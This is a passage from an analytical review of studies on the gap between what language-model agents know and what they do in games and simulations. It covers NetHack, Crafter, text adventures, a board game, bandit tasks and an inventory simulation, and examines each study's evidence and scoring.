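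The grades for correctness and conclusion sometimes differ. GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer about overeating but still concluded that players should avoid it. Llama 3.1 70B gave acceptable facts about the stairs but didn't conclude that climbing them was a mistake. The conclusion grade is the one to use for the knowing-doing gap, because an agent shows the gap only when it acts against advice it would have given.

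Seven models and five questions make 35 cases. The table below counts partial marks as passes.

| Behaviour to avoid | Models with the right conclusion | Of these, agents that faced the situation | Of these, agents that made the mistake | Mistakes among agents whose model drew the wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 | 7 | 5 | no such models |
| Eating too much | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
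| Climbing the first stairs | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Making a monster invisible | 6 | 1 | 1 | never arose |
| Praying to an angry god | 7 | 2 | 1 | no such models |
| Total | 27 | 17 | 9 | 6 of 7 |

In 17 cases, a model had drawn the right conclusion and its agent faced the situation. The agent still made the mistake in 9 of them. Among the 13 cases where the model's answer was also factually correct, the agent made the mistake in 7.

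Agents whose models had drawn the wrong conclusion made the mistake in 6 of 7 cases. Knowing the right answer may therefore have helped a little, but with so few cases, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

Of the nine cases, six come from the three Llama models, three from the two GPT models, and none from the two Gemini models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's agent made one recorded mistake, leaving by the stairs, but it is not one of the nine because the model had also drawn the wrong conclusion about it.

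The questionnaire omits o1-preview and both Claude models, the three highest scorers in NetHack with text-only input, so the study measured the gap only in models that scored lower.

### Where the examples in the paper hold up

Paglieri and colleagues illustrate the gap with three examples, and their own table supports them to very different degrees.

Six of the seven agents left the dungeon by the first staircase. The researchers write that the models knew this was a mistake, but only three of the seven had concluded that it was. Two of those three, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, left anyway, so the gap appears only in these two. The third, GPT-4o-mini, stayed in the dungeon. The other four departures were consistent with what the models believed.

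Overeating is the weakest example. In the questionnaire, four models knew the danger, and none of their agents overate. The two agents that did overate ran on models that had drawn the wrong conclusion, so this part of the table shows ignorance rather than a gap. The paper bases its claim on the prompt instead, saying that agents died from overeating "even when advised against it". The paper prints the NetHack prompt with part of the action list cut, and the closest thing to such advice in the printed version is a tip beside the "eat" command to replenish food when hungry. A reader who already knows that heroes can choke will take this as a hint not to eat at other times, but a model that doesn't know may not. If the full prompt has nothing clearer, the agents ignored a hint rather than a warning.

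Overeating would make a good test of the knowing-doing gap if someone repeated the experiment with an explicit rule about eating. The agent is shown its hero's current condition on every turn, so it doesn't need a long memory to decide whether to eat.

Five of the nine cases involve rotten food, which all seven models knew to avoid. But an agent may have lost track of a corpse's age or had bad luck, so these cases alone don't show that the agents acted against what they knew at the time.

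Without the rotten food, 4 of 10 cases remain. Two of these come from Llama 3.1 70B, whose agent misused a wand of invisibility and prayed to an angry god. Again, the agent may not have known what the wand did or that the god was angry. NetHack players don't know what many objects do until they identify them, often by trying them out, so the agent may have pointed an unknown wand at a monster to see what would happen. A player generally has to remember offending a god to know that it is angry.

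Neither forgetting nor bad luck can explain the two staircase cases, but a mix-up of commands could. In the NetHack prompt, "up" means going up a staircase, and "north" means a step towards the top of the map. In Baba Is AI, "up" is an ordinary step. An agent standing on the staircase that wrote "up" when it meant "north" would have left the dungeon by mistake. The agents gave no reasons, so this explanation remains possible.

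I think the gap the researchers described was real. Five of the seven models showed it on at least one question, and the pattern fits what the researchers saw when they read through the games. But the evidence that distinguishes the gap from forgetting or ignorance involves only two models and one staircase.

### What the grades leave out

The behaviour grade is a single pass or fail for each model and question, so it doesn't measure how often an agent had the chance to make a mistake or how often it made one. An agent that refused rotten food many times and ate it once would fail, as would an agent that ate all the rotten food it found, while one that came across rotten food only once and walked past would pass.

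The grades for different questions also affect one another. An agent that leaves the dungeon in its first few turns has little time to eat anything. Both Gemini agents failed the question about stairs but passed the one about food, perhaps partly because their games were short. Checking this would require the length of each game, which the paper doesn't give.

Hand grading adds some uncertainty. The grader has to judge whether an explanation of rotten food is correct or partly correct, and whether an agent that ate a doubtful corpse while starving made a mistake. The paper prints the grades but not the models' answers, and doesn't report whether a second person graded the answers independently. With 17 relevant cases, changing two or three grades would noticeably change the result.

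Asking and playing also differed in wording, in the amount of distracting text, and in whether the model could reason in writing, and any of these could account for the different results. In the separate conversation, the model read one short question and could write several sentences before reaching a conclusion, whereas in the game it read pages of descriptions and a map and had to reply with a command. If a model answers well after three sentences of explanation but badly in one word, it lacks room to think, and the natural remedy is to let it reason in writing first. Paglieri and colleagues list written reasoning among the methods worth trying next, and suggest that memory or further training by trial and error might narrow the gap.

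### The leaderboard since 2024

The study continues as a public leaderboard that Paglieri and colleagues update weekly. It ranks systems by their average completion across the games and marks those whose results the team has reproduced. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, takes its BALROG figures from this leaderboard, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

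The leaderboard accepts two kinds of entry. The first tests a new model, normally zero-shot as in the original study, and the example commands that Paglieri and colleagues publish with the software still set the history to 16 observations. The second keeps an existing model and changes how it plays, for example by adding written reasoning, planning or tools. Entrants may also lengthen the history. A higher score can therefore come from a better model, a better memory or both, and separating these effects requires a comparison that holds one of them fixed.

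The average is also a poor measure of NetHack performance, because NetHack makes up only one sixth of it. If GPT-4o had completed every BabyAI task and scored the same on everything else, its average would have risen from 32.3% to 36.1% without any progress in NetHack. An agent that improved its NetHack score from 0.37% to 10%, a large advance by the standards of 2024, would have raised its average by only 1.6 points.

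The 2024 NetHack scores are out of date, since a language model won a game in 2026 that would score 100 on the same scale. But the leaderboard ranks models by progress and doesn't include the five questions, so higher scores can't show whether newer models act more reliably on what they know or simply know more.

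## Crafter, text adventures and other games in which the knowledge is supplied or stated

BALROG's agents had to bring most of what they knew about NetHack from training, so a bad move could often have been due to ignorance. Other researchers have given agents the knowledge directly, as rules, official hints or recordings of expert play. If an agent still fails with that material in its context window, a lack of that information can't be the reason.

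An agent can still fail for many other reasons. The text may skip a necessary step or give a principle too general to decide a move. The agent may misread the text or miss the relevant line among 100,000 tokens of other material. Text written in advance also cannot supply situated knowledge, such as where the agent is standing. How to interpret a failure therefore depends on whether a careful player could have acted on the text.

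### Crafter with the paper in hand

*SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the academic paper that introduced Crafter. A model went through the paper paragraph by paragraph, picked out the parts that would help a player, and compiled them into notes on the game's objects, goals and actions. Every later prompt included these notes. At each step of the game, GPT-4 read a description of its surroundings and answered nine questions, such as which objects were in view and whether it met the requirements for using them. The last question was which action was best, and the software then carried out that action.

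Crafter has two measures of success. The reward is 1 for each achievement the player unlocks in a game, plus or minus 0.1 for each health point gained or lost. The score combines success rates over many games:

$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right) - 1$$

where $s_i$ is the percentage of games in which the player unlocks achievement $i$. This formula favours breadth. An agent that unlocked the same 12 achievements in every game and never the other 10 would score 11.4%. One that unlocked each of the 22 in 54.5% of its games would average the same 12 per game but score 54.5%.

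The agent, SPRING, scored 27.3%. The best conventionally trained program, DreamerV3, scored 14.5% after a million steps of practice, and human experts scored 50.5%. The rewards were closer, at 12.3 for SPRING, 11.7 for DreamerV3 and 14.3 for the experts. Because a player can lose at most nine health points overall, SPRING's reward corresponds to 12 or 13 achievements per game. GPT-4o, a later model, averaged about seven achievements under BALROG's action-only rules.

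Wu and colleagues then varied the notes and the questions separately, with five runs of each version.

| Notes in the prompt | How GPT-4 chose its action | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paper | Nine linked questions | 12.3 |
| Whole paper, minus the rule that making a wooden pickaxe requires a table | Nine linked questions | 9.4 |
| Actions and their requirements only | Nine linked questions | 8.2 |
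| None | Nine linked questions | 0.5 |
| Whole paper | Free step-by-step reasoning | 7.3 |
| Whole paper | The nine questions in one running list | 4.3 |
| Whole paper | An immediate answer | 2.4 |

The notes clearly mattered. But GPT-4 earned barely more than random play (2.1) when it had to answer immediately, even though it had the same notes SPRING used to earn 12.3.

In the most informative version, the running list, the model could see all the earlier questions and answers but often ignored them. It might correctly note that it needed a wooden pickaxe to mine the stone ahead, then forget this when it chose an action. SPRING avoids the problem by showing the model only the answers that each question depends on. This is good evidence for missing execution control, because the model had just written down the rule, its inventory was in the prompt, and the fix was to remove text, not add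 information. However, Wu and colleagues don't report how often the model forgot, and results with the running list varied widely (mean 4.3, standard deviation 3.9).

Some of SPRING's remaining failures probably come from gaps in its notes. *SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark that reuses the notes as a manual, points out that they omit the quantities needed (two pieces of wood for a table and eight stones for a furnace), so an agent that tries to build a table with one piece of wood isn't breaking any rule it has read. SPRING also never placed a stone, an achievement that random play reaches easily. Wu and colleagues explain that the Crafter paper doesn't discuss placing stones as useful. The paper does mention finding shelter, but the agent would have had to connect that with placing stones.

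Other errors came from the model itself. In a sample game that Wu and colleagues print, the agent started near a tree with an empty inventory. It first answered that it could cut wood with bare hands, then for the next two steps that it needed a wooden pickaxe, and then that it needed no tool. The pickaxe answer can't be right, because a player needs wood to make the pickaxe. For two steps the agent also answered as if it had a wooden sword, because it had just tried to make one, although the prompt stated that it had nothing.

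Wu and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 had never seen Crafter, because its training data ended in September 2021. But in *Mars* (2024), which tests agents in altered versions of the game, GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about the ordinary rules. The agent's reward of 0.5 without notes could therefore reflect a large knowing-doing gap, but it could also reflect the loss of the list of permitted actions, which was in the notes. Without that list, the agent may have named actions that don't exist, and the software would then have substituted "Do", which interacts with whatever is in front of the player. This could explain why the agent did worse than random play.

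*Mars* also reports that in one type of world that departs from Crafter's ordinary rules, an agent did worse with those rules in its prompt than without them. The rules evidently influenced the agent's actions, but they were wrong for that world.

Later results confirm that the same notes can lead to very different play. In *AgentKit* (2024), an agent with explicit planning and reflection earned about as much reward as the original SPRING, and 80% more than SPRING running on the newer GPT-4-turbo. SPRING must have lost over 40% of its reward when the model changed. *AgentKit* suggests that GPT-4-turbo was worse at spatial reasoning and more likely to get stuck because it was more consistent.

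In *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), a language model offers hints every ten steps, and a program trained by playing the game chooses the moves. The paper reports that this system outperformed agents that relied on GPT-4 throughout, including one given plain step-by-step instructions, which scored 3.4%. Leaving the moves to a trained program evidently helps, but a million or more steps of training also teach it how the game works, so the result doesn't show which of GPT-4's weaknesses the program made up for.

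### Text adventures with the official hints

*TextQuests* had each model play 25 Infocom games twice, once without help and once with the official InvisiClues hint booklets in its context window. The booklets give graded and often cryptic hints rather than a list of commands to type. Agents had up to 500 steps per game, could return to any earlier position, and could see their full history. Progress is the percentage of a game's checkpoints that the agent reached, averaged over the games.

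The last column below divides each model's gain by the progress it had still to make without hints.

| Model | Without hints | With hints | Share of the missing progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 49% |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.0% | 18.1% | 7% |

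GPT-5's gain from the hint booklets shows that it often failed without them because it hadn't found a puzzle's solution, and that it could turn many of the hints into moves. Neither finding suggests a general inability to act on knowledge. But the booklets helped some models much more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini made almost the same progress without hints but finished 28 points apart with identical booklets.

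The 29 points that GPT-5 still lacked are harder to interpret. Some hints may have been too cryptic, and a hint about a puzzle doesn't help an agent that is lost somewhere else. The researchers did not count failures by cause, but their examples point to state tracking. In *Zork I*, models remembered dropping a matchbook in the Studio when they had left it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had taken up. *TextQuests* also reports that all the leading models had trouble in *Zork I*'s maze.

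A complete log evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent has an accurate picture of its current situation. Agents went round in loops or believed they had picked up objects they had never touched, even though their own history contained all the information needed to avoid both errors. Short memory, which could explain BALROG's repeated searches, was not a factor here. Agents also repeated old actions more as the history grew.

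The published comparison doesn't include a run with the exact winning commands in the prompt. Such a run would help to separate the causes, because cryptic hints couldn't explain a failure in it. The comparison also dates from August 2025, and models have improved since. A year later, Claude Opus 5 became the first model to solve a small custom-made adventure, as the game's creator describes in *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*.

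### Expert moves without the reasons

In *LMAct*, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on simpler games. They put one recorded expert game in the model's context and had the model play from the same starting position, so that it only needed to copy the expert's moves. Every model except OpenAI's o1-mini did well, so most of these models could find the right move in the prompt and make it.

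The main experiment was harder because the models started from positions that were not in the recordings. Each model received up to 512 expert games, totaling up to a million tokens, but no explanation of the rules. The researchers let each model reason in writing on the tasks where this improved its results.

| Task | Effect of more expert games | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | o1-mini and o1-preview improved steadily | Expert level, after 256 games |
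| Walking to a target on a grid | Gemini models improved with coordinates, and some with pictures; most models got worse with a text map | Near expert level |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | One or two helped; more did harm | About half the expert score |
| Phoenix, an Atari shooting game | One helped slightly | No better than random play |
| Easy crosswords | Little effect; two models got worse | o1 and o1-preview solved almost all |
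| Chess against a very weak program | Little effect | Lost most games |

Ruoss and colleagues present the poor results as a failure to turn factual knowledge into decisions. They note that the models could discuss chess expertly but still lost to the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, which the researchers had weakened further. But they did not ask the models about the positions they misplayed, and a model that can explain what a fork is can still miss one on the board.

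The recordings were also a poor source of usable knowledge for chess. They show the moves of a much stronger version of Stockfish but not the reasons for them, and its move in one position seldom suits another. On the grid, a few examples reveal nearly everything a player needs to know. The extra games clearly helped some models in tic-tac-toe and on the grid, where a player can infer the method from examples, but many models gained nothing even there.

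In the chess experiment, models often chose illegal moves even though the prompt listed the legal ones. Picking a move from a list takes no understanding of chess, so the supplied text was specific enough to follow. But the software also rejected moves in the wrong format, so some of the moves counted as illegal may have been legal ones that the model wrote incorrectly.

In Phoenix the models did worse than random play because they tended to repeat actions. The gun fires once per press, so holding the button down fires only one shot. On the cheetah task and the text-map grid, the models' moves were mostly legal but got worse as more examples were added. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether the models misunderstood the task or struggled to use such a long context. The copying test can't settle this because it put only one game in the prompt.

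### A rulebook, a strategy guide and thirty attempts

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested agents on Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness that is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training. The agents received the rulebook, a card database and a map. They played the opening section 10 or 30 times and could keep notes between attempts. Only the last fifth of the attempts counted, so the agents had good reason to experiment in the earlier ones. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 of 21 objectives that an experienced human player achieved.

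The models' main tactical weakness was in managing fatigue. When a player suffers fatigue, cards move from the deck to a separate pile, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, so a day lasts about 15 rounds. Random play takes 3.5 per round, and the day lasts 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1 fatigue per round and 7.7 rounds per day. Epoch AI describes this as closer to random play, which is true of the number of rounds, but the two models' fatigue per round was about halfway between random and expert.

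The rulebook explains what fatigue does, but it can't specify which creature to deal with first in a given round. To keep fatigue low, an agent has to judge the current threats and what each card will achieve against them. The agents often chased objectives and left the threats in place. They may have failed to apply a known rule, or failed to predict the consequences of ignoring a threat. Epoch AI did not ask the agents for such predictions, so the fatigue figures are consistent with either explanation.

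Epoch AI also gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. It added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which Epoch AI considered modest for what was essentially an answer key. That conclusion was partly premature, because the gain was larger when Epoch AI replaced the guide later in July with one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow in play. The first guide had evidently left the agents much to work out in applying its advice.

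Newer models have also made the headline result out of date. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median human on average, and occasionally as well as the best human, according to the benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. They also learn more from practice, which Epoch AI measures by comparing an agent's best result after a full run of ten attempts with its best result when it has only two. In July this difference was indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October it was five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one version of the test, and two or three for other leading models.

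Epoch AI attributes the earlier lack of improvement to poor note-taking. An outside audit of the benchmark found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Such notes are a weak test of whether an agent acts on what it has learned, because the agent may never have written down a clear lesson.

Astra's rise also involved one card that lets a player bypass much of the fatigue and travel problem. Earlier models had access to the card's text and had even played it, but none had worked out how much it could do, which looks more like weak prediction than weak control. Epoch AI has since banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from a run without it. The page gives no fatigue figures for the newer models, so it is unclear how far their ordinary tactics have improved.

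### Knowledge that the agent states itself

In some games, the agent's own words during play are the evidence of what it knows. In *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), models played video games from the 1990s using only pictures of the screen, basic instructions and their own notes. At the start of *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening*, all the models observed that the door out of the room was at the bottom of the screen. They then pressed "down" repeatedly, wherever the character was standing. The paper cites this as an example of the knowing-doing gap.

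The statement about the door was correct but not enough to act on. Pressing "down" only walks the character into the wall unless it is directly above the door, so the player also has to know where the character is and, if necessary, move it sideways first. The paper doesn't report whether the models located the character correctly, so poor state tracking or poor visual perception could explain the error just as well as a lack of control.

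Zhang and colleagues' practice games give some support to the idea that finding a target and reaching it are separate problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both clicked on all ten markers in a test of locating things on the screen. When steering a marker through ten simple mazes, Claude completed eight and Gemini five. In the full games, agents often misread the images, and one agent in *Doom II* used up its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead.

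Written strategies in CircleCat, the game of trapping a cat with walls, provide a longer record of what an agent had understood. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, from August 2026, followed four designs of agent that revise their own advice after each game. To judge a wall, the researchers computed how much it hampered the cat's escape:

$$S(a) = 3.0\,\Delta d + 1.5\,\Delta e + 0.05\,\Delta r + B$$

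Here $\Delta d$ is the increase in the cat's shortest distance to the edge of the board, $\Delta e$ the number of exits the wall cuts off, and $\Delta r$ the reduction in the area the cat can reach. $B$ is 20 if no exit remains and 0 otherwise. Beginners tend to put the wall next to the cat, and the researchers looked for positions where another wall would score clearly higher.

In its fiftieth game, the agent whose advice included sealing shared gateways recognised that the cat was two rows from the top edge, but did not block an edge cell until the cat was one row away. The cat escaped beside the wall. The agent then lengthened its strategy text by about a tenth. In the next game, the cat again came within one row of the top, with two exits open. The agent blocked one and noted that the other was still open, and the cat escaped through it.

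By then a single wall per turn was too slow, so the mistake was in the earlier moves. The advice specified the right kind of wall but apparently not when to build it. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* suggests a more usable rule, which is to close the shared exits at the top when the cat enters the upper part of the board, before it can reach the row next to the edge. Breaking this rule would show a much clearer gap than failing to apply general advice about gateways. The researchers did not test whether supplying the rule would have saved the game.

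Other failures in the study had simpler causes. In Four in a Row, an agent with an even longer strategy text announced that its next piece would complete a vertical line of four. The move didn't win, and the agent went on to lose. It knew to look for winning moves but wrongly predicted the result of this one, even though the whole board was visible.

The Othello example is less convincing. With two legal moves left, an agent wrote that it should calculate the consequences concretely, and a few turns later it had no legal move and had to pass. The paper treats this as a failure to carry out the comparison the agent had described. But it doesn't show that the other move would have been better, and the position may already have been lost.

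The researchers also recorded people playing the same games. All nine CircleCat players got better at lengthening the cat's escape route and cutting off exits, while the agents' improvements did not last. But the human players' median win rate was 20% in both their first and last games, so they too would have seemed to learn nothing if judged only by wins.

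## Controlled tests that score knowledge and action separately

The strategy texts in CircleCat recorded what an agent believed in general, but not whether it understood the board on a particular turn. Controlled tests use tasks simple enough for a program to work out what the model should believe and what it should do. Researchers can then score the two separately at every step, and the gap becomes a rate:

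$$G = \frac{\text{steps with the right knowledge and the wrong action}}{\text{steps with the right knowledge}}$$

BALROG's questionnaire gives a crude value of 9 in 17, but each of those cases lumps several whole games together.

### Buttons with unknown payoffs

Schmied and colleagues measured the rate on a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Their prompt describes a room with coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can, and the prompt lists every earlier press and its reward. The hard part is knowing when to stop trying out buttons and settle for the best one so far.

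The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) handles this by giving a bonus to buttons the player has seldom pressed. At step $t$, the value of button $a$ is

$$V_t(a) = \bar r_t(a) + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a)}}$$

where $\bar r_t(a)$ is the button's average reward so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the player has pressed it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The player presses the button with the highest value. An untried button has an infinite value, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

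Suppose a player who has not been following the rule has made ten presses on three buttons, with $\alpha = 1$:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.52 |
| Green | 4 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| Blue | 0 | none yet | infinite | infinite |

The rule picks blue. If the reward is only 0.1, blue's value becomes 1.65 and the rule picks it again, although blue now has the lowest average reward of the three. After a second reward of 0.1, blue's value drops to 1.21 and the rule switches back to red.

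Schmied and colleagues told Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out this rule, compute the value of every button, and act on the values. The model played 64 games and made 3,200 decisions. Its knowledge counted as correct if it gave the highest value to the correct button, even if the numbers were slightly off. A press counted as optimal if the rule required it, and as greedy if it went to the best button the model had already tried, which is red in the example.

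The model's values were right in about nine decisions out of ten. The paper gives the share as 87% in the main text and 89% in the appendix, and the cells of its chart add up to 90%. Based on the chart, when the values were right, the model made the optimal press 24% of the time, a greedy press 64% of the time and some other press 12% of the time, so $G$ is about 76%. (The paper's figures of 58% greedy and 21% optimal are shares of all decisions, including those where the values were wrong.) When the values were wrong, the model made the optimal press only 6% of the time, so right values went with more optimal presses, though still far too few.

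This result is narrower than it sounds because of how the paper defines greedy and optimal presses. Once a player has tried every button, the best button tried is also the best overall, so the paper counts pressing it as optimal, not greedy. A press can be greedy only while some button is untried. Since 65% of all presses were greedy, the model must have left at least one button untried for an average of at least about 33 of its 50 presses. The knowledge it failed to use on those presses was nearly always the same, that it should try untried buttons first. The 3,200 decisions are also far from independent, because a model that keeps avoiding the same button adds a failure with every press.

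The paper prints one response, from a point when the model had pressed blue four times, green seven times and the other buttons never. The model wrote out the rule, computed 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and gave the other buttons infinite values. It then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed it, explaining that "green's current UCB is high enough to warrant another try". The formula gives 1.58 for blue and 1.62 for green, so the model's two numbers were wrong but in the right order.

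In this example, the press matched the sentence just before it. The mistake was in the model's reasoning, where it drew the wrong conclusion from the values it had listed. The scoring compares only the values with the press, so the 76% doesn't separate failures like this one from those where the model reached the correct conclusion and then acted against it.

In preliminary experiments, Schmied and colleagues also tried to change the model's habit by strongly instructing it to prioritize untried buttons and telling it that a button with an infinite value is always better than the others. The results stayed similar, although the paper gives no figures for them. This counts against the idea that the agent only needs a reminder.

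Having the software make the model try every button once at the start did help. Gemma 2 27B then performed nearly as well as the UCB rule for the rest of the game, so it could evidently choose well among buttons it had tried.

This test comes closer than any game result to isolating execution control. The prompt contains the full history, so the model doesn't have to remember anything, and the rule doesn't require it to predict a button's reward. A preference for familiar rewards could still produce the same presses. That preference can be reasonable in ordinary play with 20 buttons, where 50 presses leave little time to profit from exploring and the 9B and 27B models lost less reward than the UCB rule did. But in the knowing-doing test, the model had explicit instructions to follow the rule.

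### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models, 2B and 9B, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earned a high reward. The models wrote their own reasoning before each press, and the training rewarded or penalised the reasoning and the press together. An answer with no valid action lost the model 5 points. The researchers tested the models on sets of buttons that were not used in training.

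Training reduced regret, the reward a player loses by not always pressing the best button. The 2B model also explored more. Before training it tried about 40% of the buttons in a ten-button game, and 30,000 training updates added 12 percentage points. An extra reward of 1 point for each new button raised the share to about 70%. The results for the 9B model were less consistent. The main text reports lower regret, but in one setting in the appendix the untrained model did better, perhaps because exploring gives up a lot of reward in such a short game.

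The 2B model also tended to press whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave low rewards. In a test with artificially repetitive histories, it did so 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model. Training cut the rate from 70% to 35% when the history contained up to ten repetitions, but the tendency remained strong in more repetitive histories.

Reasoning mattered a great deal to the result, since a 2B model trained to answer without it barely matched an untrained one that reasoned first. But imitation worked even without reasoning. Schmied and colleagues trained a model on 32,000 games played by the UCB rule, and the model's regret came close to the rule's, whether the examples included the calculations or only the presses. Paglieri and colleagues had suggested that a model may have too little computation available to choose well when it answers.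 The imitation result suggests that, at least for this task, a model can choose well within that limit if trained to.

The researchers also trained the 2B model on tic-tac-toe, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against an opponent that moved at random, and from −0.95 (losing nearly every game) to 0 against a strong search program. The prompt listed the legal moves, and without that list the trained model averaged only 0.45 against the random opponent. The model therefore still had some trouble working out which squares were free, even though the prompt also showed the board.

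The paper says that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but it doesn't measure this directly. The researchers trained only the smaller models, but measured the gap only in the 27B model because the smaller ones had trouble computing the UCB values. The tic-tac-toe experiment doesn't score knowledge separately, so the trained models may have played better partly because they learned better moves, not only because they acted on what they already knew.

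### Running an import business

Few decisions have a formula for the right answer, so Deb and Krishnan's STOCKTAKE uses a reference policy instead. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer whose customers want about 20 units a week. Shipping a unit by sea costs about $4 and takes three weeks, while flying it in costs $15 and takes one. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or on its way costs $1 a week. An agent that spots trouble early can restock by sea, but one that spots it late has to pay for air freight or run out of stock.

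Six hidden conditions change during the 26 weeks: demand, the supplier's reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. The agent sees only indirect signs of them. The supplier's scorecard is always one grade too favourable, and the first week of a canal closure looks exactly like a false alarm. Nothing the agent does affects the hidden conditions, so Deb and Krishnan could test every model and both comparison policies on the same sequence of events.

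The simpler comparison policy ignores all the signs. Each week it orders enough to bring the total in stock and in transit up to

$$S = \mu L + z\sigma\sqrt{L}$$

where $\mu$ is the average weekly demand (20), $\sigma$ its usual variation (4), $L$ the time an order has to cover (4 weeks), and $z$ a safety factor (1.67). This comes to about 93 units.

The reference policy in STOCKTAKE receives the same weekly report as the agent. It keeps a set of probabilities for each hidden condition and updates them with every report. It then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions in each, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. Other business simulations have compared agents with a policy that could look up the hidden facts. An agent may fall short of such a policy just because it was never told those facts, but that can't explain a shortfall in STOCKTAKE.

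The skill score places the agent's total cost between those of the two policies:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{simple} - C_{agent}}{C_{simple} - C_{reference}}$$

In one game, the simple policy spent $9,101, the reference policy spent $6,932 on average, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Sonnet 5 spent $562 less than the simple policy, and the reference policy spent $2,169 less, so Sonnet 5's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

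Two further measures use the explanation the agent must write with each order. A small language model reads each explanation and lists the problems mentioned. Detection lag is the number of weeks between the start of a problem and the agent's first mention of it. The knowing-doing rate, where lower is better, is the share of weeks in which the agent correctly named a current problem but still ran out of stock.

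The runs, which finished in July 2026, covered 50 games per model.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average lag, in weeks | Knowing-doing rate | Skill | Games cheaper than the simple policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 26% | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 34% | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | 24% | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | 26% | −0.23 | 28 |

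The two models with the worst skill scores were the quickest to name problems. The agents noticed problems somewhat less uniformly than the second column suggests, because it counts a problem as named even after a single late mention. They named a real problem in 69% to 80% of the weeks that had one. Grok 4.5 also had the highest weekly share, but it still did worse than a policy that does not detect problems.

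The knowing-doing rate is a poor guide to which models acted well. Claude Sonnet 5 had its highest rate, 43%, in games with long port congestion, where it also had its best average skill, 0.70. An agent can run out of stock because of an order it placed, or didn't place, weeks before it could have known about the problem. All four models also ran out more often in weeks when they named a problem than in weeks when they missed one (34% against 19% for Claude), most likely because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause a stockout. Deb and Krishnan point out both difficulties and don't rank the models by this rate.

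The rate also fails to detect agents that overreact. An agent that buys expensive protection against every problem rarely runs out of stock, so it gets a good knowing-doing rate despite very high costs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this in a game where the canal closed for two weeks. It recognised the closure at once, then locked in its freight price for four weeks, flew in extra units, and ordered another 80 units when it already had 117 on the way. Its skill for the game was −1.45.

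Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in the game that scored 0.26. It noticed the port congestion in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order. It placed more sea orders later, but none in weeks 22 to 24. In week 22 it had no stock, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit. Those units were stuck behind the congestion it had already diagnosed. The importer ended four weeks in a row with empty shelves, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week.

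Claude did worse than the simple policy in nine games, and in each it spent more on air freight than the entire cost difference between the two. About nine in ten of those air orders came during a real disruption, so it was overpaying to solve actual problems. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the games with a spike in freight prices, it never locked in its price in advance, even though it mentioned the spikes in its explanations.

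Deb and Krishnan conclude that bad actions raised these models' costs more than failures to notice problems did. The comparison between models supports this, since models that were nearly equal at detecting problems had very different costs. They attribute the two weakest models' losses to overreaction, but they base this on reading the records of play, not on a breakdown of costs. They also don't calculate how much the missed problems added to costs. One way to do so would be to replace the reference policy's probabilities with each model's written diagnoses and measure how much the policy's costs rise.

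STOCKTAKE isolates state tracking but doesn't separate bad prediction from missing execution control, so either could explain Claude's refusal to order in week 22. Claude may have expected the 104 units to arrive soon, in which case it acted sensibly on a bad forecast. Asking the agent each week to predict its stock three weeks ahead would provide the evidence needed to distinguish the two explanations.

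### Keeping a running total

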